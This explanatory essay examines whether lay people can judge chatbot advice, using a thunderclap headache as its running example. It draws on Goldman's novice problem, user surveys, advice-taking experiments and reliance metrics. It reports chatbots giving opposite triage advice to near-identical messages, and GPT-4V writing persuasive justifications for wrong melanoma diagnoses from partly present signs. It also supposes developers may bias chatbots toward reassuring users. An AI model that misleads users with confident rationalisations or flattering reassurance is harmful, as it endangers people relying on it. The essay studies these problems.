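# Can lay people judge the advice of advanced AI systems, especially in emergencies?

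## What a lay person has to judge

An advisory AI is an AI system that recommends an answer or a course of action and leaves the decision to a person. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are familiar examples. People ask them about symptoms, debts, leases and approaching storms, then have to decide whether to follow the advice. Many are lay people in the field they ask about, meaning that they lack the training to work out or check the answer on their own. A surgeon is a lay person when she asks about her tax bill. Philosophers have long asked how well lay people can tell good advice from bad, and the question has become a practical one as chatbots have spread.

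Suppose a man gets a sudden, very severe headache one evening and asks a chatbot whether he should go to hospital. One possible cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a rare type of stroke that causes bleeding on the brain. The NHS page *Subarachnoid haemorrhage* says to call 999, the British emergency number, for a sudden headache that is extremely painful and does not go away. Chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), do not always give that advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that two participants in an experiment typed very similar descriptions of such a headache, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to seek emergency care.

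### Three judgements

The man may wonder whether the answer on his screen is right. Advice is right when it recommends the best action given what anyone could have known at the time, and the outcome alone does not settle that. According to NICE's *Aneurysmal subarachnoid haemorrhage* (2022), a guideline summary for clinicians, most people with a "thunderclap" headache, one that peaks within one to five minutes, do not have a bleed. NICE still instructs clinicians outside hospital to refer suspected cases to emergency care immediately. So the advice to go is right even for a man whose scan turns out to be clear.

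To judge the answer directly, he would need either some medical knowledge or a rule written for people without it. The NHS sentence about calling 999 is such a rule, because he can tell whether the pain came on suddenly and whether it is still there. But he has to know the rule exists and look for it while in pain, and many questions have no such rule.

He can also try to judge the adviser by asking how often this chatbot is right about sudden headaches. He can answer this without knowing any medicine if someone has counted the chatbot's right and wrong answers across many cases. Those cases have to be similar to his, because a chatbot that explains blood tests well may be poor at deciding who needs an ambulance. He can learn very little about the chatbot's accuracy from a single conversation. Each of the two participants with the headache saw only one answer, so neither could know that a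 nearly identical message had received the opposite answer.

The quality of the advice also depends on what the user typed. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) discusses a user who writes only that he feels dizzy and asks what to do. It recommends replying with a question and a few brief precautions, because the message doesn't show how urgent the case is. If the user then adds that one side of his body is weak, he needs emergency care. If he adds that he had skipped a meal and quickly recovered, and he has no warning signs, advice on looking after himself might be enough. A doctor draws out facts like these by interviewing the patient, but a chatbot user decides for himself what to mention and may not know which symptoms matter. A man who writes "terrible headache, should I worry?" has left out how fast the pain came on, which NICE tells clinicians to establish. Even an adviser with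 an excellent record can fail him without that information, and he may not know that he left it out.

### Trust, reliance and explanation

Trust is a person's attitude towards an adviser, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows the advice. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, as the man does if he lies down in the dark room. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, as he does if the chatbot tells him to go to hospital and he decides to sleep it off.

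People can trust two sources about equally but be more likely to follow advice from one of them. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers about where they look for health information. The workers' trust varied little between types of source, but what they did with the information varied more. Of those who used chatbots, 48% followed the advice, a lower share than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Only 63 respondents used chatbots, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but the survey shows why asking people about trust is a poor substitute for watching what they do.

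An explanation consists of the reasons an adviser gives for a particular piece of advice, for instance that a headache which peaks within minutes can be a sign of bleeding. Users given an explanation can try to assess the advice itself, whereas published information about the system as a whole, such as its test results, is evidence about whether the adviser is reliable.

### How many people ask

KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had asked an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Sixteen per cent had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, the decision facing the man with the headache. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 20% of adults use chatbots for medical advice. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because KFF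 also counted general information and included mental health. Many people also see AI answers without seeking them out, and 60% of adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

In a further poll, in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Speed is the main attraction. In the earlier poll, 65% of users said a major reason was that they wanted quick information or support. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Some of them may have no other source of advice, so needless distrust of the chatbot can also do harm. Hua and colleagues cite an analysis by Costa-Gomes and colleagues of more than 500,000 health-related conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more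 common in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed.

Users mostly think well of the health information they get from AI. Of those who had asked about physical health, 69% told KFF they trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not asked. Even so, 58% of these users followed up with a doctor. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. A wrong but reassuring answer can also seem helpful, so this finding is weak evidence that people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

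In a KFF survey, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false in health information from a chatbot, and 80% were confident that they could do so with information from a doctor. Most patients probably can't check a doctor's statements any better than a chatbot's, so the higher figure more likely reflects their opinion of doctors than their ability to judge what doctors say.

### Goldman's novice and the experts

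In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001) gave the problem a modern form in *Experts*, in part as a response to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that a lay person's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind because she lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion. Goldman accepts that she usually lacks those reasons, but says she may have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert has good ones, and he looks for possible sources of them.

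His novice faces two supposed experts who disagree. She has no opinions in their field that she would dare to use against them, and she cannot become an expert before she has to choose. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help her:

- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the two by "meta-experts", including formal credentials;
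- signs of interest or bias;
- their track records.

A chatbot user often has only one adviser, but she is in the novice's position once the chatbot's answer conflicts with advice from a web page, a relative or another chatbot.

Arguments are the easiest of these for her to obtain, since a chatbot will supply reasons for as long as she keeps asking, but they are hard for her to use. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a novice cannot assess its truth and "exoteric" if she can. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, and the novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Goldman does allow that she can use arguments indirectly. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages a reply, she may infer that the first knows more, even though she cannot assess the rebuttals themselves. Quick and smooth replies may also suggest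 mastery, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without it. Chatbots write quickly and smoothly on nearly everything, so their users can learn very little from these signs.

Agreement is cheap to obtain as well, because a second chatbot takes seconds to consult. Goldman shows with a piece of probability theory why it may be worth nothing. Let H be some claim, and suppose that expert X believes it. The weight of that evidence is the likelihood ratio

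P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert Y agrees, the novice should multiply this by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. This is true even if Y doesn't always agree with X. In an invented example, X believes H in 80% of the cases where it is true and 20% of those where it is false. That ratio of 4 moves a novice from even odds to 80% confidence. If an equally reliable Y reached the same view independently, the combined ratio would be 16 and her confidence would rise to about 94%. But if Y echoes X four times in five, whether X is right or wrong, her confidence stays at 80%.

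In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption. He agrees with Goldman that counting experts is often a bad idea. A chatbot user can hardly find out which kind of Y she has. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes. A telephone nurse who asks her own questions reaches her conclusion more independently, so her agreement should count for more.

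Credentials are a weaker guide to a chatbot's competence than to a person's. On Goldman's account, established authorities certify a trainee when they are satisfied that she has mastered the field's methods and knows its basic facts. A chatbot's closest equivalent is a score on a professional examination or some other test. Users can often find such scores, but an examination whose questions include all the necessary information does not test whether a system asks about a symptom the patient forgot to mention.

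A lay person can find some evidence of an adviser's interests, which Goldman calls one of the more accessible things a novice can learn. Goldman cites a study of published reports on cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Anyone can find out which company sells a chatbot, but it is much harder to work out how the company's interests bias a given answer. A developer may want its chatbot to please users, and so to reassure them, but it may also fear blame and prefer a chatbot that sends everyone to a doctor. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because the other experts a novice consults will have the same bias. Competing developers may share the biases described here.

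Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best source of evidence. To use it, she has to know which of the expert's past answers were correct. She can sometimes find out, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time (esoteric) can be one that anyone can judge at another (exoteric). In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Similarly, a novice who doesn't know how to fix an air conditioner can see whether it runs after the repair. Goldman adds that it should recover faster than untreated ones do.

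That last condition matters a great deal for medical advice. Most thunderclap headaches are not bleeds, so a man who follows a chatbot's advice to lie down in the dark and feels better by morning has learned almost nothing about the quality of the advice. He may well trust the chatbot more anyway. Another man, whom it sends to hospital for a scan that finds nothing, may trust it less, although it advised him correctly. Researchers use the term "ground-truth feedback" for learning afterwards whether the advice was right. Users readily get such feedback on advice about a recipe or a broken printer, but for the decisions where it would be most valuable they often get none, or get something that only resembles it. Developers also replace their models often, and one version's track record may not hold for the next.

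### What makes an emergency different

An emergency is a situation in which a person must act before a deadline, one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other, and the person cannot try again. The headache meets all three conditions. NICE notes that a CT scan, the first investigation for a suspected bleed, is most accurate within six hours of the first symptoms. Checking the chatbot's answer uses up some of that time.

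Clinicians call it undertriage to recommend less urgent care than a case needs, and overtriage to recommend more. According to GPnotebook, a reference site for health professionals, up to 65% of people with an untreated subarachnoid haemorrhage die within a year, and diagnosis and treatment can reduce this to 18%. Suppose, for illustration, that one sudden headache in twenty is caused by such a bleed. If a hundred people with sudden headaches stayed at home and never got treatment, roughly two more would die within a year than if they had all gone to hospital. If they all went, 95 of them would turn out not to have a bleed. They would lose an evening and add to crowding in emergency departments, which delays care for other patients, but few people would consider the two mistakes equally serious. An adviser that is right about emergencies will therefore raise many false alarms, and its users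 may take those for errors.

Goldman considered an adviser's track record the novice's best evidence. But few people have enough thunderclap headaches to keep their own record of a chatbot's answers, and someone who wrongly stays at home may die before getting a second attempt. The deadline also leaves little time to compare arguments, check credentials or find an independent opinion. The man can still use what somebody worked out beforehand, such as the NHS rule about calling 999, or a count of how often this chatbot gets such cases right.

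## How calibrated trust is measured

Trust is calibrated when its level matches how often the adviser is right in that kind of case. A man with a sudden headache can't count how often a chatbot is right about sudden headaches, but researchers can come close by picking questions whose answers they already know, making sure that some of the advice is wrong, and watching what people do with it. They have tried several measures of calibration, but some of the most common don't show whether people follow right advice more often than wrong advice, which is what matters most to the person deciding.

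### First answer, advice, final answer

In most of these experiments, a participant, called the judge, answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits Sniezek and Buckley with introducing this set-up, the judge-adviser system, to study consultation systematically. The adviser is typically a stranger the judge never meets, and in many newer experiments it is a machine.

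When the answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that two cities are 200 km apart, the adviser says 300 km, and she settles on 230 km. She has closed 30 km of the 100 km gap between her guess and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had copied it.

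In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 samples with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that participants moved 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. The average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either, so the researchers treat 0.5 as the rational weight and conclude that people rely too much on their own opinions. Participants moved 48% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested high quality, 37% towards those with a neutral description and 32% towards those whose description suggested poor quality.

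None of these figures measures whether people relied on advice well, because the formula does not include the true answer. The woman should have moved much further if the cities are 310 km apart, and not at all if they are 190 km apart, but her weight of advice is 0.3 in both cases. Bailey and colleagues could code the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the results they pooled, so for most of this literature it is hard to say whether a higher weight would have been better.

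Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a field of coloured dots, showed them a computer's recommendation, and let them revise their estimates. At first the recommendations were very accurate, and participants gave them an average weight of 0.57. This was higher than the usual 0.39 but still too low. Participants' final answers were off by 1.58 percentage points on average, while the recommendations were off by only 0.75, so participants would have halved their error by copying the recommendations. When the experimenters made the recommendations much worse, the weight fell to 0.32. It recovered only to 0.46 once the recommendations were good again.

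Participants in that experiment saw the true answer after every trial, and they seem to have needed that feedback. Before they had any on the first bad recommendation, they still gave it a weight of about 0.50. People asking about symptoms rarely get that kind of correction.

Averages can also mislead. As Love and colleagues point out, a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and copies it the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 but never compromises. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which hides people who react against it. And many decisions don't allow a compromise, such as whether the man with the headache goes to hospital. For a choice between two options, researchers need to count which advice a person follows and which he rejects.

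### Switching and holding firm

The simplest measure is how often people's final decisions match the advice, but many of those decisions would have been the same without it. If someone already meant to go to hospital and a chatbot tells them to go, their going doesn't show that they relied on it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore exclude all cases where the person's first answer already matches the advice, and define two measures on the rest.

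- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she held firm.

Calibrated trust can be measured with two percentages: how often people follow advice when they were wrong and the system was right, and how often they keep their own judgement when they were right and the system was wrong. If a man plans to sleep off a thunderclap headache and his chatbot tells him to go to hospital, his case counts towards the first. If he plans to go and the chatbot tells him to lie down, it counts towards the second. Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both. Someone who always follows advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never does scores the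 reverse, so the two scores need to be read together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, finds that both measures are now in common use, although researchers still disagree about which measures to adopt. It also warns that people can report high trust without relying on a system appropriately.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, one of whom they later excluded. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fakes written to order. After giving a first answer, half the participants saw only the AI's advice, while the others also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted in the text. The AI was a simple text classifier that was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that exactly half of its advice was wrong. They didn't tell participants how accurate the classifier was.

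Without highlighting, participants switched to right advice in 29.59% of the cases where they should have, and held firm against wrong advice in 71.87%. They switched to wrong advice in the other 28.13%, almost the same rate as for right advice. They kept their first answer about seven times in ten whether the advice was right or wrong, so it is hard to agree with the researchers that the 71.87% figure is a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

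With highlighting, the share of right advice that participants switched to rose to 38.87%, a borderline result (p = 0.05). The share of wrong advice they rejected fell to 69.45%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Participants could therefore tell right advice from wrong slightly, switching to 39% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice. But only 56.3% of their final answers were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People are very bad at spotting fake hotel reviews, and participants had little knowledge of their own to check the AI against.

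### A hundred decisions

An invented example shows why discrimination matters so much. Four people make the same 100 decisions, each between a right option and a wrong one. An adviser recommends the right option 80 times. Anyone who rejects the advice takes the other option.

Dave follows every recommendation and gets 80 decisions right.

Ann follows 90% of the advice, and she is equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. She follows 72 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes the right decision in 74 of the 100 cases.

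Bill has heard that the adviser is right 80% of the time, so he follows 80% of its advice, also chosen at random. He gets 64 right by following advice and 4 by rejecting it, a total of 68.

Carol follows 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. She makes 72 correct decisions by following advice and 12 by rejecting it, for a total of 84.

Bill's reliance matches the adviser's reliability exactly, and he does worst. For people who can't tell right advice from wrong, the arithmetic is simple. If the adviser is right with probability r and they follow a share f of its advice at random, the share of decisions they get right is

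f × r + (1 − f) × (1 − r).

With r at 0.8, this equals 0.2 + 0.6f, which rises steadily until f reaches 1. If the adviser is right more than half the time and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, someone who can't tell good advice from bad does best by following all of it. Bill may be perfectly calibrated, in that he believes each recommendation has an 80% chance of being right, but he is mistaken to follow only 80% of them.

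Carol also follows 80 recommendations, 72 right and 8 wrong. A researcher who recorded only how often people took the advice would find no difference between her and Bill, although she gets 16 more decisions right.

### Sensitivity

Signal detection theory provides a single number for what Carol has and Bill lacks. Researchers developed the theory to describe observers who have to decide whether a faint signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, is real. Here right advice plays the part of the signal. Let H be the share of right advice that a person follows and F the share of wrong advice that she follows. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

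d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28, and 40% becomes about −0.25. Carol's sensitivity is therefore 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.53. Ann and Bill each have H equal to F, so their sensitivity is 0. They differ only in what the theory calls bias, their general readiness to follow.

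The separation is useful because many things can change how willing people are to follow advice without making them better at judging it. The formula, applied to the averages Schemmer and colleagues report, gives a sensitivity of about 0.04 for participants who saw only the AI's verdict and 0.23 for those who also saw the highlighted words.

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025), two psychologists at Paderborn University, used the theory to test whether telling people to be sceptical helps. They had 131 people, some in a laboratory and some online, sort 216 images into two classes. Depending on the version, participants either separated real photographs from AI-generated ones or sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples. They did this first alone and then again (at least a day later in the laboratory version) with what they believed was advice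 from an AI. The experimenters had actually made up the advice, which was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, and then 90% again.

Before the second session, the experimenters told all participants that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They also told one group that some errors might be obvious to a human and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest. This group was to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

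Peters and Scharlau used d′, a measure of sensitivity, to assess how well people told the two classes of image apart, not how well they told right advice from wrong. The average d′ was 0.95 without advice and 1.83 with it. It reached 2.46 on images where the advice was right and fell to 0.28 where it was wrong, well below what people had managed alone. Instructing people to be sceptical didn't help. Advice improved sensitivity by 0.85 in the sceptical group, slightly less than the 0.89 in the other group. The sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice, and wrong advice reduced their sensitivity almost as much as it did the other group's. Only one of the four versions of the experiment, the shapes task in the laboratory, produced the results the researchers had expected.

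In the invented example, this would mean that the instruction may have led a few people who would have acted like Ann to act like Bill instead. It gave them a reason to reject more advice but no new way to work out which advice to reject. Peters and Scharlau compare the instruction to chatbot disclaimers, which warn users that answers may be wrong. Their participants received the instruction only once, before they started, and the researchers mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce overreliance.

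When the advice contradicted their earlier answer, participants switched to it about 74% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong, with hardly any difference between the groups. That corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 1.05, far higher than any in the hotel-review experiment. Part of the gap may be unrelated to the advice, because the "first answer" came from an earlier session, and anyone who sorted the images better the second time would also seem to have switched to right advice more often than wrong. But the participants could also do a fair part of this task unaided, which gave them much more to compare the advice with than a lay person has.

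### Stated confidence

Some advisory AIs attach a level of confidence to their answers, and a user might hope to discriminate with its help. To check whether the stated levels are honest, researchers sort a large number of answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

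calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share right − stated confidence|.

Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with 90% stated confidence and gets 48 right, and gives another 40 with 60% stated confidence and gets 24 right. The first batch is 80% correct, a gap of 10 percentage points, and the second has no gap. Weighting each gap by its batch's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points. Gaps in either direction count as positive, so overconfidence on some questions can't cancel out underconfidence on others.

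A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence statements are useful. A chatbot that is right 80 times in 100 and says "80% sure" every time has a calibration error of zero, but its users can't tell which answers to doubt. Another chatbot might say "98% sure" on 50 questions and get 49 right, then say "62% sure" on the other 50 and get 31 right. It is also right 80 times in 100, with a calibration error of zero, but a user could act at once on the confident answers and ring a nurse about the others.

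Researchers can measure how well calibrated a person's trust is by asking her how likely each piece of advice is to be right. If she knows only that the adviser is right 80% of the time, she can answer "80%" to every question and still get a perfect calibration score over the whole batch. To be calibrated for each kind of case, she would also need some way to tell the kinds apart.

### Two sources of loss

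Counting mistakes can suggest the wrong remedy. Ann follows wrong advice 18 times and rejects right advice 8 times, so overreliance seems to be her main problem and following less advice seems to be the solution. But Bill follows less advice than she does, and he gets six fewer decisions right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow its advice too little, yet most of their losses come from accepting wrong advice.

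Their solution is to compare people with an ideal chooser. It starts from the cases where a person's own answer and the AI's differ, and defines her reliance level as the share of those cases in which she takes the advice. The method then needs four scores:

- the baseline, which is what she would score by always following the AI or always keeping her own answers, whichever is better;
- the benchmark, which is what an ideal chooser would score by picking the better answer in each case, using all the information available and knowing how often each source is right in cases like it;
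- the score of an ideal chooser who has to take the AI's advice exactly as often as the real person does, but picks the best cases in which to take it;
- her actual score.

The drop from the benchmark to the restricted chooser's score is the reliance loss, the amount lost by following advice too often or too rarely. The further drop to her actual score is the discrimination loss, the amount lost by following advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance between baseline and benchmark, so that results from different experiments share a scale. They also measure scores in payoffs, so one kind of mistake can count more than the other.

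The 100 decisions can illustrate the method if we also assume that each person's first answer differed from the advice and that an ideal chooser could choose correctly in every case from its details. The benchmark is then 100 and the baseline 80. The losses, counted in decisions, are as follows.

| | Advice followed | Decisions right | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
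| Ann | 90 | 74 | 10 | 16 |
| Bill | 80 | 68 | 0 | 32 |
| Carol | 80 | 84 | 0 | 16 |

Bill has no reliance loss, since the ideal chooser would also follow 80 recommendations, though not the same ones. The table also shows why a reliance loss isn't always worth correcting. Dave could avoid his only by learning to tell good recommendations from bad ones. If he just followed fewer recommendations, he would end up like Ann and then like Bill.

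Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirms that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow the AI from cases where they shouldn't. On this evidence, raising or lowering people's general trust in such a system would do little good. To help, an explanation would have to show them when the AI was likely to fail.

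In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that they would have done better in every condition by always following it. Discrimination loss was smaller when participants were told the AI's accuracy than when they were shown a heatmap of influential words. The last experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, concerned defendants' risk of being rearrested. People who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction followed it at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. The judge-adviser procedure, which always asks for a first answer, may therefore change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiment.

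When lay people judge advice, a large discrimination loss can mean that they overlooked clues they could have used, which a clearer display might fix, or that they lacked the knowledge to use them, which it would not. This is because the ideal chooser uses every clue in the case, including clues that only an expert would understand. The main calculation by Guo and colleagues also treats the experiment's results as if the chooser had known them in advance. This gives an upper limit on what anyone could achieve, although a more cautious version supported the same conclusions.

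### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants had little at stake in any of these decisions. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each right answer on top of a fixed fee, and the Paderborn laboratory offered €40 to its three best performers. Peters and Scharlau caution that their results may not carry over to law, finance or medicine. It isn't clear whether people would judge advice better or worse when more is at stake. Someone frightened by a headache might check an answer much more carefully than a participant checks a hotel review, or might believe the first reassuring sentence.

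Experimenters also tend to make advisers wrong more often than they would be in use, because they need enough errors to study. Schemmer and colleagues show that a person scores higher than the AI alone only if she rescues more decisions by rejecting wrong advice than she spoils by rejecting right advice. Carol rescues 12 and spoils 8, so she beats Dave by 4. Suppose the adviser improves until it is right 95 times in 100, and Carol still follows 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. She now rescues 3 decisions and spoils 9.5, so she gets 88.5 right and Dave gets 95, although her sensitivity is still 1.53. At those rates, she beats Dave only if the adviser is right less than about 86% of the time. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong can therefore make independent judgement look much more valuable than it would be with a good adviser, at least when both kinds of mistake are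 equally bad.

Finally, participants seldom choose whether to consult the adviser. Fewer than 5% of the studies pooled by Bailey and colleagues looked at optional advice, and Guo and colleagues assume in their framework that people always consult the AI before deciding. Outside the laboratory, people decide whether to ask, and KFF found that those who ask AI about their health trust it more than those who don't. Many presumably ask because they have no answer of their own, like a man who has no idea what his headache means. He has no first answer to keep or abandon, so neither of Schemmer and colleagues' measures can be applied to him.

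## What an explanation does to a lay person's judgement

A man who doesn't know what his headache means can still ask the chatbot to explain its advice. Goldman doubted that an expert's arguments would help a novice much. But people find some explanations more convincing than others even in fields they know nothing about, and that impression could help them judge the advice. Whether it does depends on how often wrong answers also come with convincing explanations.

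### When a convincing explanation is evidence

The arithmetic is the same as for Goldman's second expert. Odds are the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a chatbot that is right 80% of the time starts at odds of 4. Once a reader has found the explanation convincing, her odds should be

odds afterwards = odds before × P(convincing, if the answer is right) ÷ P(convincing, if the answer is wrong).

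Suppose she finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.125, so a convincing explanation raises the odds that the answer is right from 4 to 4.5, and her confidence should rise from 80% to about 82%. If she found the explanation convincing for only 30% of wrong answers, the ratio would be 3, the odds would rise to 12, and her confidence should be about 92%.

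Unconvincing explanations matter more to her decisions than convincing ones, because only they can give her a reason to reject an answer. In the 90-and-80 case, an unconvincing explanation lowers the odds that the answer is right from 4 to 2. The answer is still 67% likely to be right, so she should follow it if following a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If she had two options and took the other one whenever the explanation was unconvincing, she would get 76 decisions in 100 right, compared with 80 if she followed every answer. In the 90-and-30 case, an answer with an unconvincing explanation is only about 36% likely to be right, and she would get 86 decisions in 100 right by rejecting such answers.

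Both rates depend on the reader as well as on the text. A neurologist would find many wrong explanations of a headache unconvincing that a lay person would accept. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable people find it, from its utility, which is whether it helps them do what they are trying to do, such as decide more accurately. Developers can make explanations more plausible by making the writing better. But if that makes wrong answers more convincing as quickly as right ones, the ratio doesn't improve and neither do the reader's decisions. (Whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the answer, is a separate matter.)

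### Moles and melanomas

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They had first read a short guide to the warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and tried two practice cases.

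An image classifier also diagnosed each photograph. The researchers picked the images so that it was right on exactly 10 of the 12, which is close to how accurate it really was. Participants decided about every image twice, once with the AI's help and once without it, and each participant got one of four kinds of help:

- the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence level, with no further explanation;
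- a heat map showing which areas of the photograph had contributed to the diagnosis;
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis;
- a few lines of text written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and told it to explain to a lay person why the image had received that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no part in the diagnosis, so its explanation was a justification written afterwards.

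With AI help of any kind, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of the improvement came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be due to chance. So participants raised fewer false alarms but missed about as many cancers, and missing a cancer is by far the worse mistake.

Splitting the images by whether the AI was right shows how the four kinds of help differ. The figures are changes in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

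| Help given | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of help rank in the same order in the first two columns. Compared with the bare diagnosis, text explanations made right advice about 50% more helpful and wrong advice about 50% more harmful. People would produce this pattern if they just followed the AI more often. Text explanations seem to have made participants more like Dave, who follows everything in the invented example with 100 decisions, and not more like Carol, who can tell some of the bad advice from the good. Because the classifier was right five times in six, following it more often still raised their scores.

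The overall advantage of text over the bare diagnosis (7.7 points against 4.8) was not statistically significant. However, participants' performance dropped significantly more with text when the AI was wrong instead of right (p = 0.035).

One of the misleading cases shows why the text was hard to resist. The photograph showed an unusual but benign mole, the classifier called it a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis with remarks such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented signs. More often, it cited a real warning sign that was only partly present or hard to make out. A participant who checked the remark against the photograph could well have found it more or less true. But the text didn't include how often harmless moles are lopsided too, which she needed to know to judge whether the remark was good evidence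 of melanoma.

Poor explanations also persuaded participants. Three dermatologists graded the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, participants with text did about 12 points better than those with a heat map and 9 points better than those with similar photographs. Being persuaded helped them only because the diagnosis was right. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News report on the study, adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This is a bad sign for the ratio in the odds formula, because a vague explanation fits a wrong answer as easily as a right one. When the AI was wrong, text also made participants' confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right.

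### How often the AI has to be right

The table allows a rough estimate of when a lay person is better off with the text than with the bare diagnosis. Text added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If r is the share of cases in which the AI is right, text gives better results on average when

4.8 × r > 6.5 × (1 − r),

which is true when r is more than 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. In the experiment r was 83%, and text came out 2.9 points ahead.

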